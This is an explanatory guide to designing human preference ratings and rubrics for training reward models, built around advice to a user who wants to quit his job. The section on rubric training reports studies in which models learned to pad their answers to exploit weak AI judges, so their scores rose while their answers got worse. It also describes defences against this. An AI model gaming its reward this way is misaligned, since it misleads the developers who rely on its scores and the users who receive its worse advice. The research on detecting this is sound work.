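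*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early figure for rater agreement, based on comparisons of summaries. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report kappa, a measure of agreement, for NVIDIA's earlier dataset before and after they removed disagreements.

| Work | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with one another | 72% |
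| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened raters | 72.6% |
| The same | Unscreened raters from the same suppliers | 77.3% |
| *HREF* | Each rater with the others | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Before filtering | kappa 0.49 |
| The same | After filtering | kappa 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | After filtering | kappa 0.89 |

The high values at the bottom mostly reflect the filtering. In both datasets, three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. For HelpSteer2, they also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. This filtering gives the reward model cleaner labels, but it would make any group of raters look more consistent.

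Unfiltered agreement is easy to misread too. Suppose that one answer really is better, and that two raters each find it with probability $p$ and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.84$, this gives 73%, close to the figure for OpenAI's screened raters. But $p = 0.16$ gives the same result, so the team can't tell from agreement whether its raters are usually right or usually fooled. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed more than the screened ones did, which doesn't mean that screening made the raters worse. Similarly, removing the workers with the lowest agreement did not improve the summarisation data.

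The formula also assumes a single better answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though some conversations had to concern their values or a controversial subject. People who opened with nearly identical messages still preferred different answers. One group of such messages came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had all asked whether God exists.

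Raters shouldn't be trained out of this sort of disagreement, because it isn't a mistake. Before the conversations, participants scored how much various qualities matter in an assistant. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with scores spread widely in both directions. So people largely agree that advice should be accurate but disagree about which values it should reflect.

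Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in a larger survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each of whom chose between answers to 20 everyday requests. Some answers stressed personal freedom and others stressed economic and physical security, a choice close to the one facing the user who wants to quit. Preferences varied widely within every country.

The team can separate the two kinds of disagreement by having ten raters judge the same pair before and after they see the relevant facts. If the raters agree once they know what losing the insurance would cost, the disagreement came from an error. If half still think the freedom is worth it, they probably differ in values. Filtering out disputed pairs would discard these cases, and averaging the ratings would train the assistant to favour whichever group is larger.

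Who is in the group then matters. In another PRISM experiment, Kirk and colleagues let random samples of 10 to 100 people pick a favourite model and measured how well that choice suited everyone else. Small samples more often picked a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the United States, all-male samples chose less well for the whole population than representative samples did. Samples of white participants chose slightly better for the whole population but worse for non-white participants, a difference that was not visible in the average. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was an option.

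These results concern what people like. Kirk and colleagues warn that a preference can work against a person's interests when that person is short-sighted or lacks information. A representative group of raters makes the ratings fairer, but the team can't learn from them whose business will survive.

### What a majority vote can fix

If three independent raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. If a shared liking for encouragement lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288, or 35%. Adding more raters makes the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

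| Raters per pair | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

Real raters make both kinds of error, so majority voting improves accuracy less than the middle column suggests. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of five or six raters raised this only to 80.6%, whereas five equally accurate raters with independent errors would have reached about 90%.

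A mixture of easy and deceptive sentences would produce this pattern. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the sentences and 15% of the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. A majority vote of five raters is then right 99% of the time on the easy sentences and 3% on the deceptive ones, or 80% overall. Other mixtures would also fit, but in this one voting raises average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the deceptive sentences.

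Voting did better on summaries. The majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for one rater. If the raters voted independently and the researchers were always right, the match would be 81%. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and allowing for their mistakes lowers the prediction to about 78%, so the votes behaved almost as if they were independent. Errors shared by raters and researchers would not show up in this comparison.

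Extra votes on one pair also use money that could pay for labels on more pairs. A label's value for training grows roughly with the square of its lead over chance, which is how often it is right minus how often it is wrong. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a lead of 0.4, so single votes on three different pairs are worth 3 × 0.4², or 0.48. The majority of three such votes on one pair has a lead of 0.57 and is worth 0.32. One rater is therefore enough for most of the 10,000 comparisons. The team should have many people judge a smaller set to study disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues did by collecting at least ten judgements on each of 2,582 requests.

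### Pairs, scores, ties and reasons

A choice between two answers is quick to make and can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it doesn't record whether either answer was good, as a score for each would. In PRISM, participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100. They couldn't see the number, so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer and can be turned into rankings but not recovered from them. They admit that scoring takes more mental effort, that one person's scores may waver, and that a 70 from one participant may not mean the same as a 70 from another.

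In HelpSteer2, raters scored each of two answers on a five-point scale and then compared them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated closely with these comparisons (0.90). But when two answers had the same score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparing answers side by side reveals differences that a coarse scale doesn't capture.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of judgement for the same answers and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The model trained on helpfulness scores was right 93.0% of the time, and the one trained on plain comparisons 91.5%. Giving strong preferences two or three times the weight of slight ones raised the comparison model's accuracy to 92.7%. Training the helpfulness-score model further on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. These gaps are small, and in the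 HelpSteer3 work NVIDIA's researchers stopped using RewardBench because top models were already close to the maximum score and some of its pairs contained clues to the right answer. The results support collecting both kinds of judgement when the team can afford it, but they give no reason to expect either format to correct biased ratings.

When raters are asked how strongly they prefer an answer, they use the words differently. In HelpSteer3, raters supplied by Scale AI often called one answer "better", whereas ratings from those supplied by a second firm, Translated, clustered around no overall preference. The firms may have trained their raters differently, or the second group's requests may have been easier. A team with two suppliers should give both the same 100 pairs of answers before it assumes that "much better" means the same thing to each group.

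Developers also disagree about whether to let raters choose a tie. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. The HelpSteer researchers left the tie option out of both datasets because they wanted raters to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. But many HelpSteer2 pairs still ended up as ties once the researchers averaged several people's choices, and they discarded those pairs before training. Forcing a choice does little harm if indifferent raters pick at random, but it adds to shared bias if they tend to pick the warmer answer. The team can check which happens by using the pilot's pairs that give identical advice in different tones. For personal advice, the team should allow ties and add an option for "this depends on something the user hasn't said", with a space to name it.

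A written reason shows what the rater noticed. Community Alignment includes one for 44% of its comparisons, and HelpSteer3 asked for 10 to 50 words each time. A 30-word reason takes about a minute to type, or roughly 170 hours over 10,000 comparisons. Reasons have so far been less useful as training data. On RewardBench, models that learned to write out the HelpSteer2 raters' reasons before choosing scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for the same kind of model trained on the choice alone. Reasons mainly help the team check whether people who chose answer A noticed that it left out the insurance. Asking for them on a random tenth of comparisons would be enough for that.

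Raters can also choose from more than two answers. Picking the best of four yields three comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others, and ranking all four yields six. McAleese and colleagues had contractors score four reviews of the same code side by side because scores are more consistent within one set than across sets. Comparing more answers means more reading for raters. PRISM's researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words, which also stopped length from influencing the ratings, but that is too short for most advice about leaving a job.

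Asking raters to compare four answers is of little use if the answers all say the same thing. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 models and found that only 30% of the sets contained at least one answer stressing security over self-expression. When they instead asked a model to write four answers representing "diverse values", the figure rose to 53%. Models trained towards a particular value on these more varied answers beat their originals about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with roughly half the time for models trained on answers from ordinary sampling. An AI judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers but doesn't show that people benefited.

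The finding matters for the team because raters can't prefer a cautious answer they aren't shown. Lambert advises collecting comparisons on answers from the model being trained. The prompt for diverse values is compatible with this advice, but it makes the answers less like what the model would normally write.

### Search results, AI critiques and over-reliance

Web search is the simplest help to give raters. HelpSteer3's raters could look up claims this way but could not use language models. However, a rater has to suspect a claim before she looks it up.

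An AI critic can show raters which part of an answer may be wrong. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments on mistakes in code. To get mistakes whose locations they knew, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors did when reviewing code themselves. On mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

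CriticGPT's comments also included trivial points and invented bugs far more often than people's did. When contractors started from its comments and could edit them, the resulting critiques covered more real problems than those people wrote unaided, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added new ones, so they may easily have overlooked problems that CriticGPT missed.

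The researchers also tried the critic on other tasks, using ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Comparing the two figures doesn't fairly measure how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had selected as suspicious. The figures do suggest that a critic can help identify which answers most need a second look. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the assisted ratings improved an assistant, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

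Jain and colleagues examined that danger with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, well above the crowd workers. The AI ran many times on each sentence, and on the 280 sentences where its verdicts were most divided, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

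They then gave different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 raters each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the same 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
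| All of these and a confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, even though the interface warned them that the AI could be mistaken. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit. Only the evidence without the verdict produced a significant improvement overall.

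When the researchers repeated the evidence-only version with several raters per sentence and combined the votes with the AI's, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted raters worked in a later round and many had done the task before. In a third round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped these more experienced raters significantly, and showing them the full output with the verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. Help that works in the first week of a six-week contract may therefore reduce accuracy by the fifth, so the team should keep a small group working without it throughout.

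All of these tasks had a right answer. For advice, an assistant could retrieve the rules on keeping health insurance after resigning, or the source of A's statistic, and show them to raters. It shouldn't say which answer is better, because an AI judge may favour encouragement as much as people do, and raters who follow it would then share its bias. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less blindly on AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. If raters record a first choice, then see the evidence and can change their answer, the team could also learn which facts alter their judgement.

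### Dividing the 10,000 comparisons

Requests differ in what a rater can see, so the team can divide its judgements unevenly among them. The division below is a starting point, which the team should revise using the pilot's results.

| Requests | Judgements | Raters | Question and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, tone and short summaries | 5,500 | One screened contractor per pair | Pair with strength and a tie option |
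| Advice that depends on checkable facts | 2,500 | One screened contractor per pair | First choice, then evidence without a verdict, then final choice |
| Advice with costly omissions or hidden errors | 1,000 | One expert per pair, by subject | Pair, a score for each answer and a reason |
| Quarrels, risky plans and reassurance | 1,000 | Ten people of varied backgrounds on each of 100 pairs | Deliberately varied answers, a score for each and an "it depends" option |

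At half an hour each, the expert judgements would take 500 hours and could cost more than the other 9,000 together. If that is too much, the team should cut judgements from the first row before the third, because the assistant will learn very little from another thousand opinions on the tone of resignation letters after the first few thousand.

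## Writing the instructions and the rubric

After dividing its 10,000 comparisons among raters, the team has to tell them what to judge. The reward model learns to predict raters' answers to the question they are shown, so changing a few words of that question can change what the assistant learns.

### What a rater can know

| Question | What the rater can know | What she has to guess |
|---|---|---|
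| Which do you prefer? | Her own reaction | Nothing |
| Which is more helpful? | Whether each answer addresses the request as written | What the user meant, and his circumstances |
| Which follows these rules better? | Whether the text meets each concrete rule | How to apply the vague ones |
| Which will the user be glad of in a month? | What the text and general experience suggest | His savings, his customers and what he will do |

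A rater can answer the first question with complete authority, but only because it is about her own preference. She may prefer answer A because it is cheerful, whether or not it helps the user. The second question requires her to judge from the user's point of view, and two careful raters may still disagree about whether his message asks for a decision or for encouragement.

If the rules are concrete, the rater can settle the third question mostly from the text. She can check whether an answer mentions health insurance, but if the rule is that advice must be "responsible", she still has to guess. The drawback of concrete rules is that anything the rule-writer forgot doesn't affect the rating.

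The fourth question comes closest to measuring lasting benefit, but the rater knows the least about it. She also can't learn from her mistakes, because nobody tells her a month later whether she was right. OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the company first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. A user can also be glad of an answer without being better off. For example, someone whom flattery has led into a lasting quarrel may stay grateful for the support.

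Still, people do judge their own requests differently later. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people hand subjective personal decisions, such as whether to quit a job, to assistants. They analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 participants. Participants were often unaware of how they used assistants this way, and said they were dissatisfied once they saw the analysis. They were unhappy about the habit, so asking about any single answer would probably not have revealed it.

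The team can keep the aim of the fourth question without asking raters for a forecast. It can ask them whether the advice depends on a fact the user left out, whether the answer mentions this dependence, and whether the user could undo the first step it recommends. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised version says the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. A rater can see whether an answer does this.

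### Instructions that developers have given

For the final evaluation of InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI asked raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. Helpful answers were clear, addressed the question the user meant to ask, and didn't assume facts they hadn't been given. If a request was too confusing, a helpful answer asked for clarification. Harmless answers, among other things, didn't give bad real-world advice.

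OpenAI also told raters how to weigh these qualities against each other. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Raters could favour the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside high-stakes domains such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Besides ranking the answers, raters gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice.

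These rules mostly favour B in the running example, because A assumes that the user can afford to resign. But a rater who finds A's encouragement much more helpful has to decide whether a career choice counts as high-stakes, and OpenAI's examples don't settle that. If she then turns to the question about a customer assistant, she is again judging by her own preference.

While collecting the training data, OpenAI had used the opposite order, telling raters to put helpfulness first. Putting the other two first would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, and OpenAI worried that the model might start refusing innocent ones. It described the order in the final evaluation as what it really cared about. A team that does the same trains the assistant towards one target and tests it against another. The test may reveal the difference, but its results aren't used to train the assistant.

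OpenAI's current practice is less well documented. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, uses leaked internal documents to describe a programme in which hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico describes the steps. Reviewers read the user's message and summarise the user's goal in one sentence. They compare four ChatGPT answers and mark at least three elements that fit, or fail to fit, the behaviour OpenAI expects. They then score each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justify their choice in writing. They take extra care with medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources.

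Reviewers watch for flattery, a patronising tone, emojis, "AI-speak" and answers in which ChatGPT describes itself as if it were human. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the assistant is allowed to say that it found some information, but not to speak "as a chef" or claim to know what an experience is like.

The one-sentence summary can determine the scores that follow. B serves the user better if the reviewer writes that he wants to know whether to quit, but A does if she writes that he wants encouragement to quit. The advice team could copy this step and have two raters write the summary separately. If their summaries differ, the request is ambiguous, and an answer that asks the user what he wants deserves credit.

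Project Lily also gives reviewers some of the context that most raters lack. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that they see a summary of the user's past interactions, which can include personal circumstances and sometimes location. A reviewer might learn from it that the user has two children and no savings. The summary also exposes private details to a stranger, and OpenAI acknowledged that its privacy filter can miss some of them.

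Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that other teams check it. A's invented statistic about new businesses could therefore pass unless the missing source made a reviewer suspicious. A contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. These accounts all retell 404 Media's reporting, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

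Developers can also explain a rule by pairing a request that the assistant should refuse with a similar one that it should answer. According to Futurism, the magazine *Inc.* uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, a data firm whose contractors help train models such as Claude. Under these guidelines, a chatbot should not answer a question about how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how intruders avoid security. Surge replied that the document was several years old and only for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, so it illustrates the format better than it shows what raters follow now.

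The advice team could usefully pair a user who has two years of savings and a signed customer with one who doesn't mention money, because the same encouragement suits the first and is reckless for the second. Examples like these are worth including only if they are hard. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have such obvious answers that they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The team can find hard examples among the pairs its pilot raters disagreed on.

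### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric turns such rules into separate, weighted criteria, and a person or a model marks each one as met or not. HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, applies this method to medical advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them, nearly ten per conversation, and a model marks whether each is met.

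A model that marks this way agrees with people about as much as people agree with one another. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three leading models with human graders on medical and science criteria. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and is 100 for perfect agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is within the range of agreement between human graders reported for HealthBench and a similar benchmark. Agreement doesn't rule out mistakes that people and models share.

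By 2025, the leading models' average scores on HealthBench had doubled within a year, but the models were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context. B's question about savings is an example of seeking context, so a rubric for personal advice should explicitly reward questions like it.

Developers also use rubrics for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the data firm Scale AI had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, usually while it could see a good reference answer. They asked for criteria that drew on expert knowledge, covered several aspects of quality, reflected how much each aspect mattered, and made sense on their own. The basic score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

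$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, such as avoiding misinformation, had a weight of 0.9.

One of their published examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs in the first four hours. The formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric awards 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining the caution, and 8 for three lesser criteria, and it deducts 1 for not mentioning the danger of the full dose. An answer that recommended all 780 units could still earn 5 points for the formula, 3 for using the patient's data, and 2 for interpreting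 one of his test results. After the deduction, it would score 9 of 22 points, or 41%, for advice that could seriously harm him.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a seven-billion-parameter model by testing the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. In the three rubric rows below, an AI judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up points.

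| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Marking with a rubric worked much better than marking without guidance. But when the model wrote the rubric without a reference answer, it had almost no advantage over showing the judge a good answer. Personal advice rarely has a reference answer, so the team should have an expert write one, or at least list what a good answer must cover, before a model drafts the criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a newer method for generating rubrics, which matched human-written rubrics better than its competitors on four benchmarks. Its average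 correlation with the human-written rubrics was still only 0.428, which is another reason for expert review.

A generic list for all requests also performed poorly, because it left out what each request needed. A criterion like "Is accurate and concise" wouldn't catch the missing insurance warning.

A large caveat to these gains is that in the main experiments the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training scores and marked the tests. A trained model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher on the tests even if its answers were no better.

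### Scoring the two answers about quitting

Suppose an expert writes four criteria for the question about quitting. An answer gains 2 points for taking the user's wish seriously, 4 for addressing his savings and 4 for naming a reversible first step. It loses 6 for urging him to resign when his finances are unknown.

A gains 2 points and loses 6, for a total of −4. B meets all three positive criteria and scores 10. If A added two stock sentences, one telling the user to watch his savings and one saying he could try the business at weekends first, its score would rise to 4, even though it would still urge him to resign on Monday. If the expert had also forgotten the negative criterion, this padded version of A would score 10 and tie with B.

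With the negative criterion in place, B still wins, but that may not help during training. The usual algorithm samples several answers from the assistant for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the assistant writes only variants of A, the padded one scores highest in its group, so the assistant learns to pad. Adding the two sentences earns 8 points, whereas deleting the reckless advice earns only 6 and requires a different answer.

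*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on medical advice, proposes addressing this problem by grouping related criteria and awarding points only if an answer meets the whole group. For the quitting question, the three criteria about money could form one group worth 14 points, the sum of their weights ignoring the minus sign.

| Scoring method | A | A with two stock sentences | B |
|---|---|---|---|
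| Add up all four criteria | −4 | 4 | 10 |
| Leave out the negative criterion | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Require all three money criteria together | 2 | 2 | 16 |

In the last row, the padding earns no points because the answer still urges resignation. The team should also replace "Addresses savings", which the stock sentence satisfies, with a stricter criterion that it fails: "Asks how many months his savings would last, and makes the advice depend on it".

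### When assistants learn the rubric

The evidence that assistants do this is recent and comes mostly from medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had started marking as met were rejected by all three of a group of leading models.

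With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the late gains were illusory. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's scores did not decline. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

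The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but both failed in similar ways. In 36% of cases, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, they gave credit for something the answer had not stated or had not supported. In the rest, they accepted something related but different, or merely on the same topic. All three kinds of error would favour the padded version of A. A judge could mistake a remark about weekends for a trial period, or count any mention of savings as advice about them.

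A better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric to compare them, but preferred the original model's answers when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to faults that the rubrics left out.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to adding up the criterion scores. The researchers trained models with four and eight billion parameters on medical rubrics, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. The table shows the results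 for the smaller model.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by about five points, but it cut appropriateness by more than half and made answers four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

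Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gave each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. But appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's level. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could therefore still apply, since no way of combining criteria can penalise a fault that none of them mentions. The untrained model's caution also explains part of the gap, because its cautious answers scored well on appropriateness while omitting most of what the rubrics asked for.

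A model, not clinicians, judged both measures. The damage also didn't appear in every field. When that judge and one from a different model family compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and general dialogue. They disagreed about science. Advice about quitting resembles the medical cases in that one decision matters far more than the rest, but that is only an analogy.

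The two papers support opposite advice on whether to split a long criterion. Splitting it helps because a judge is more likely to accept an answer that meets only half of a long criterion, but if the parts earn separate points, the assistant can score by meeting only the easy ones. The team could have the judge check each part separately and have software award the points only if all of them pass. This makes the score stricter. If a criterion has three parts and the judge recognises each one 92% of the time when it is met, independently of the others, an answer that meets all three passes only 78% of the time.

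### Detailed rules or the rater's judgement

Rules help raters notice omissions. A rater who would never have thought of health insurance looks for it if it is on her list. This addresses one of the biases that quick ratings reward. Rules also let the team trace a bad score to a particular criterion and fix it. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped AI judges of every size tell practitioner-approved answers from deliberately altered ones, and helped small judges most. Inexperienced raters may benefit in the same way.

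But a list covers only what its writer foresaw, and a rater who works through it may give full marks to an answer she would never want to receive. Rules can also introduce a shared bias. If their writer is unusually cautious, every rater who follows them becomes cautious too. Developers also differ on how much to rely on rules for the assistant itself. Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character.

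It is safer to collect both overall judgements and rubric scores than to rely on raters' unaided judgement, which produced the preference for agreement and confidence in the first place. The rater first picks the better answer overall, then marks the criteria, and the team compares her choice with the rubric totals. If a padded answer outscored the one she chose, the rubric probably needs repair. If she chose the padded answer despite its lower score, she may have been charmed by something the rubric rightly didn't reward. An expert can review a sample of these disagreements and decide whether the rubric or the rater was at fault.

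The criteria should be strict about facts and omissions without judging the user's goals. For example, the criterion worth −6 penalises urging resignation *without knowing the finances*, so an answer that encouraged a user with two years of savings to resign wouldn't lose those points.

### Piloting and revising

The team can test two wordings on the 40 pilot pairs in which one answer leaves out bad news. It randomly splits its raters into two groups, gives each group one wording, and has five raters in each group judge each pair, which makes 200 judgements per wording. Suppose 40% of judgements favour the complete answer when the question is "Which is more helpful?", and 60% do when raters first have to say what each answer leaves out. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about ten points either way, so the second wording is clearly better. A five-point difference would be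 too small to show which wording is better. Raters should also mark any instruction that confused them, and the team should rewrite those first.

A rubric needs a different test, which the team can run before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The advice team can do the same by adding a stock sentence about savings to some answers and deleting the insurance warning from others. If the first edit raises the score by more than the second lowers it, the rubric isn't ready.

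If a model will do the marking, the team should compare its verdicts on each criterion with experts' verdicts, and count criteria wrongly marked as met separately from those wrongly marked as unmet. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on medical criteria, 37.1% of one cheap model's verdicts wrongly marked a criterion as met, and only 1.0% wrongly marked one as unmet. Because such errors fall mostly in one direction, they are a shared bias that an assistant will learn to exploit.

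The team's experts should write the negative criteria themselves, after reading a few dozen of the assistant's worst answers. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the negative criteria that a model had written, the trained assistant's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that these criteria were too vague to matter, because predicting a model's typical mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

Every revision changes what raters are asked to judge, so the team should store the version of the instructions with each rating. OpenAI amended InstructGPT's instructions whenever they proved confusing or inconsistent. Revising them weekly instead of daily, with a short note on what changed and why, would spare raters some confusion. After each revision, raters can judge the same 100 pairs again. If their choices shift noticeably, the team shouldn't treat the old and new ratings as interchangeable.

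Some revisions have to wait until training begins, because the assistant finds loopholes that nobody predicted. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family also scores the assistant's answers every 20 training steps, and a growing gap between its scores and the training judge's is a warning to stop. Rubric dropout itself removes a random part of the rubric at each step so that the criteria keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the assistant's errors. A stronger judge using the same rubric can't detect what the rubric omits, so the team should also have a few raters who have never seen the criteria compare the assistant's answers from before and after training.

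## Paying raters and setting their pace

Careful instructions help only if raters are paid enough for the time it takes to follow them. Suppose the team pays 3 dollars for each comparison. A rater who skims for 4 minutes finishes 15 comparisons an hour and earns 45 dollars. A rater who takes 12 minutes, long enough to look up answer A's statistic, finishes 5 and earns 15 dollars. The 10,000 comparisons cost 30,000 dollars either way, but the careful rater has a strong reason to speed up or leave.

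For careful work to earn 45 dollars an hour, the team has to spend 9 dollars on each comparison, or 90,000 dollars on the batch. If it pays raters 9 dollars per comparison, the skimmer will earn 135 dollars an hour, still three times as much as the careful rater, so the team has to pay raters for their time instead.

Careful labels are worth three times the price of skimmed ones only if they are sufficiently more accurate. A label's value rises with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds chance (50%), so that margin must be at least 1.73 times as large for careful labels (the square root of three). If raters who skim are right 65% of the time, careful raters must be right at least 76% of the time. This assumes that raters who skim are right more often than not, because extra labels can't correct a bias the raters share.

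### What each form of pay rewards

| Form of pay | What it rewards | Likely failure on the question about quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Per task | Speed, and choosing short tasks | The rater skims the answers or skips the request |
| Hourly | Time spent working | She takes longer than she needs |
| Hourly with a time cap | Finishing before the cap | She stops before checking the statistic |
| Bonus | Whatever the bonus measures | She neglects everything else |
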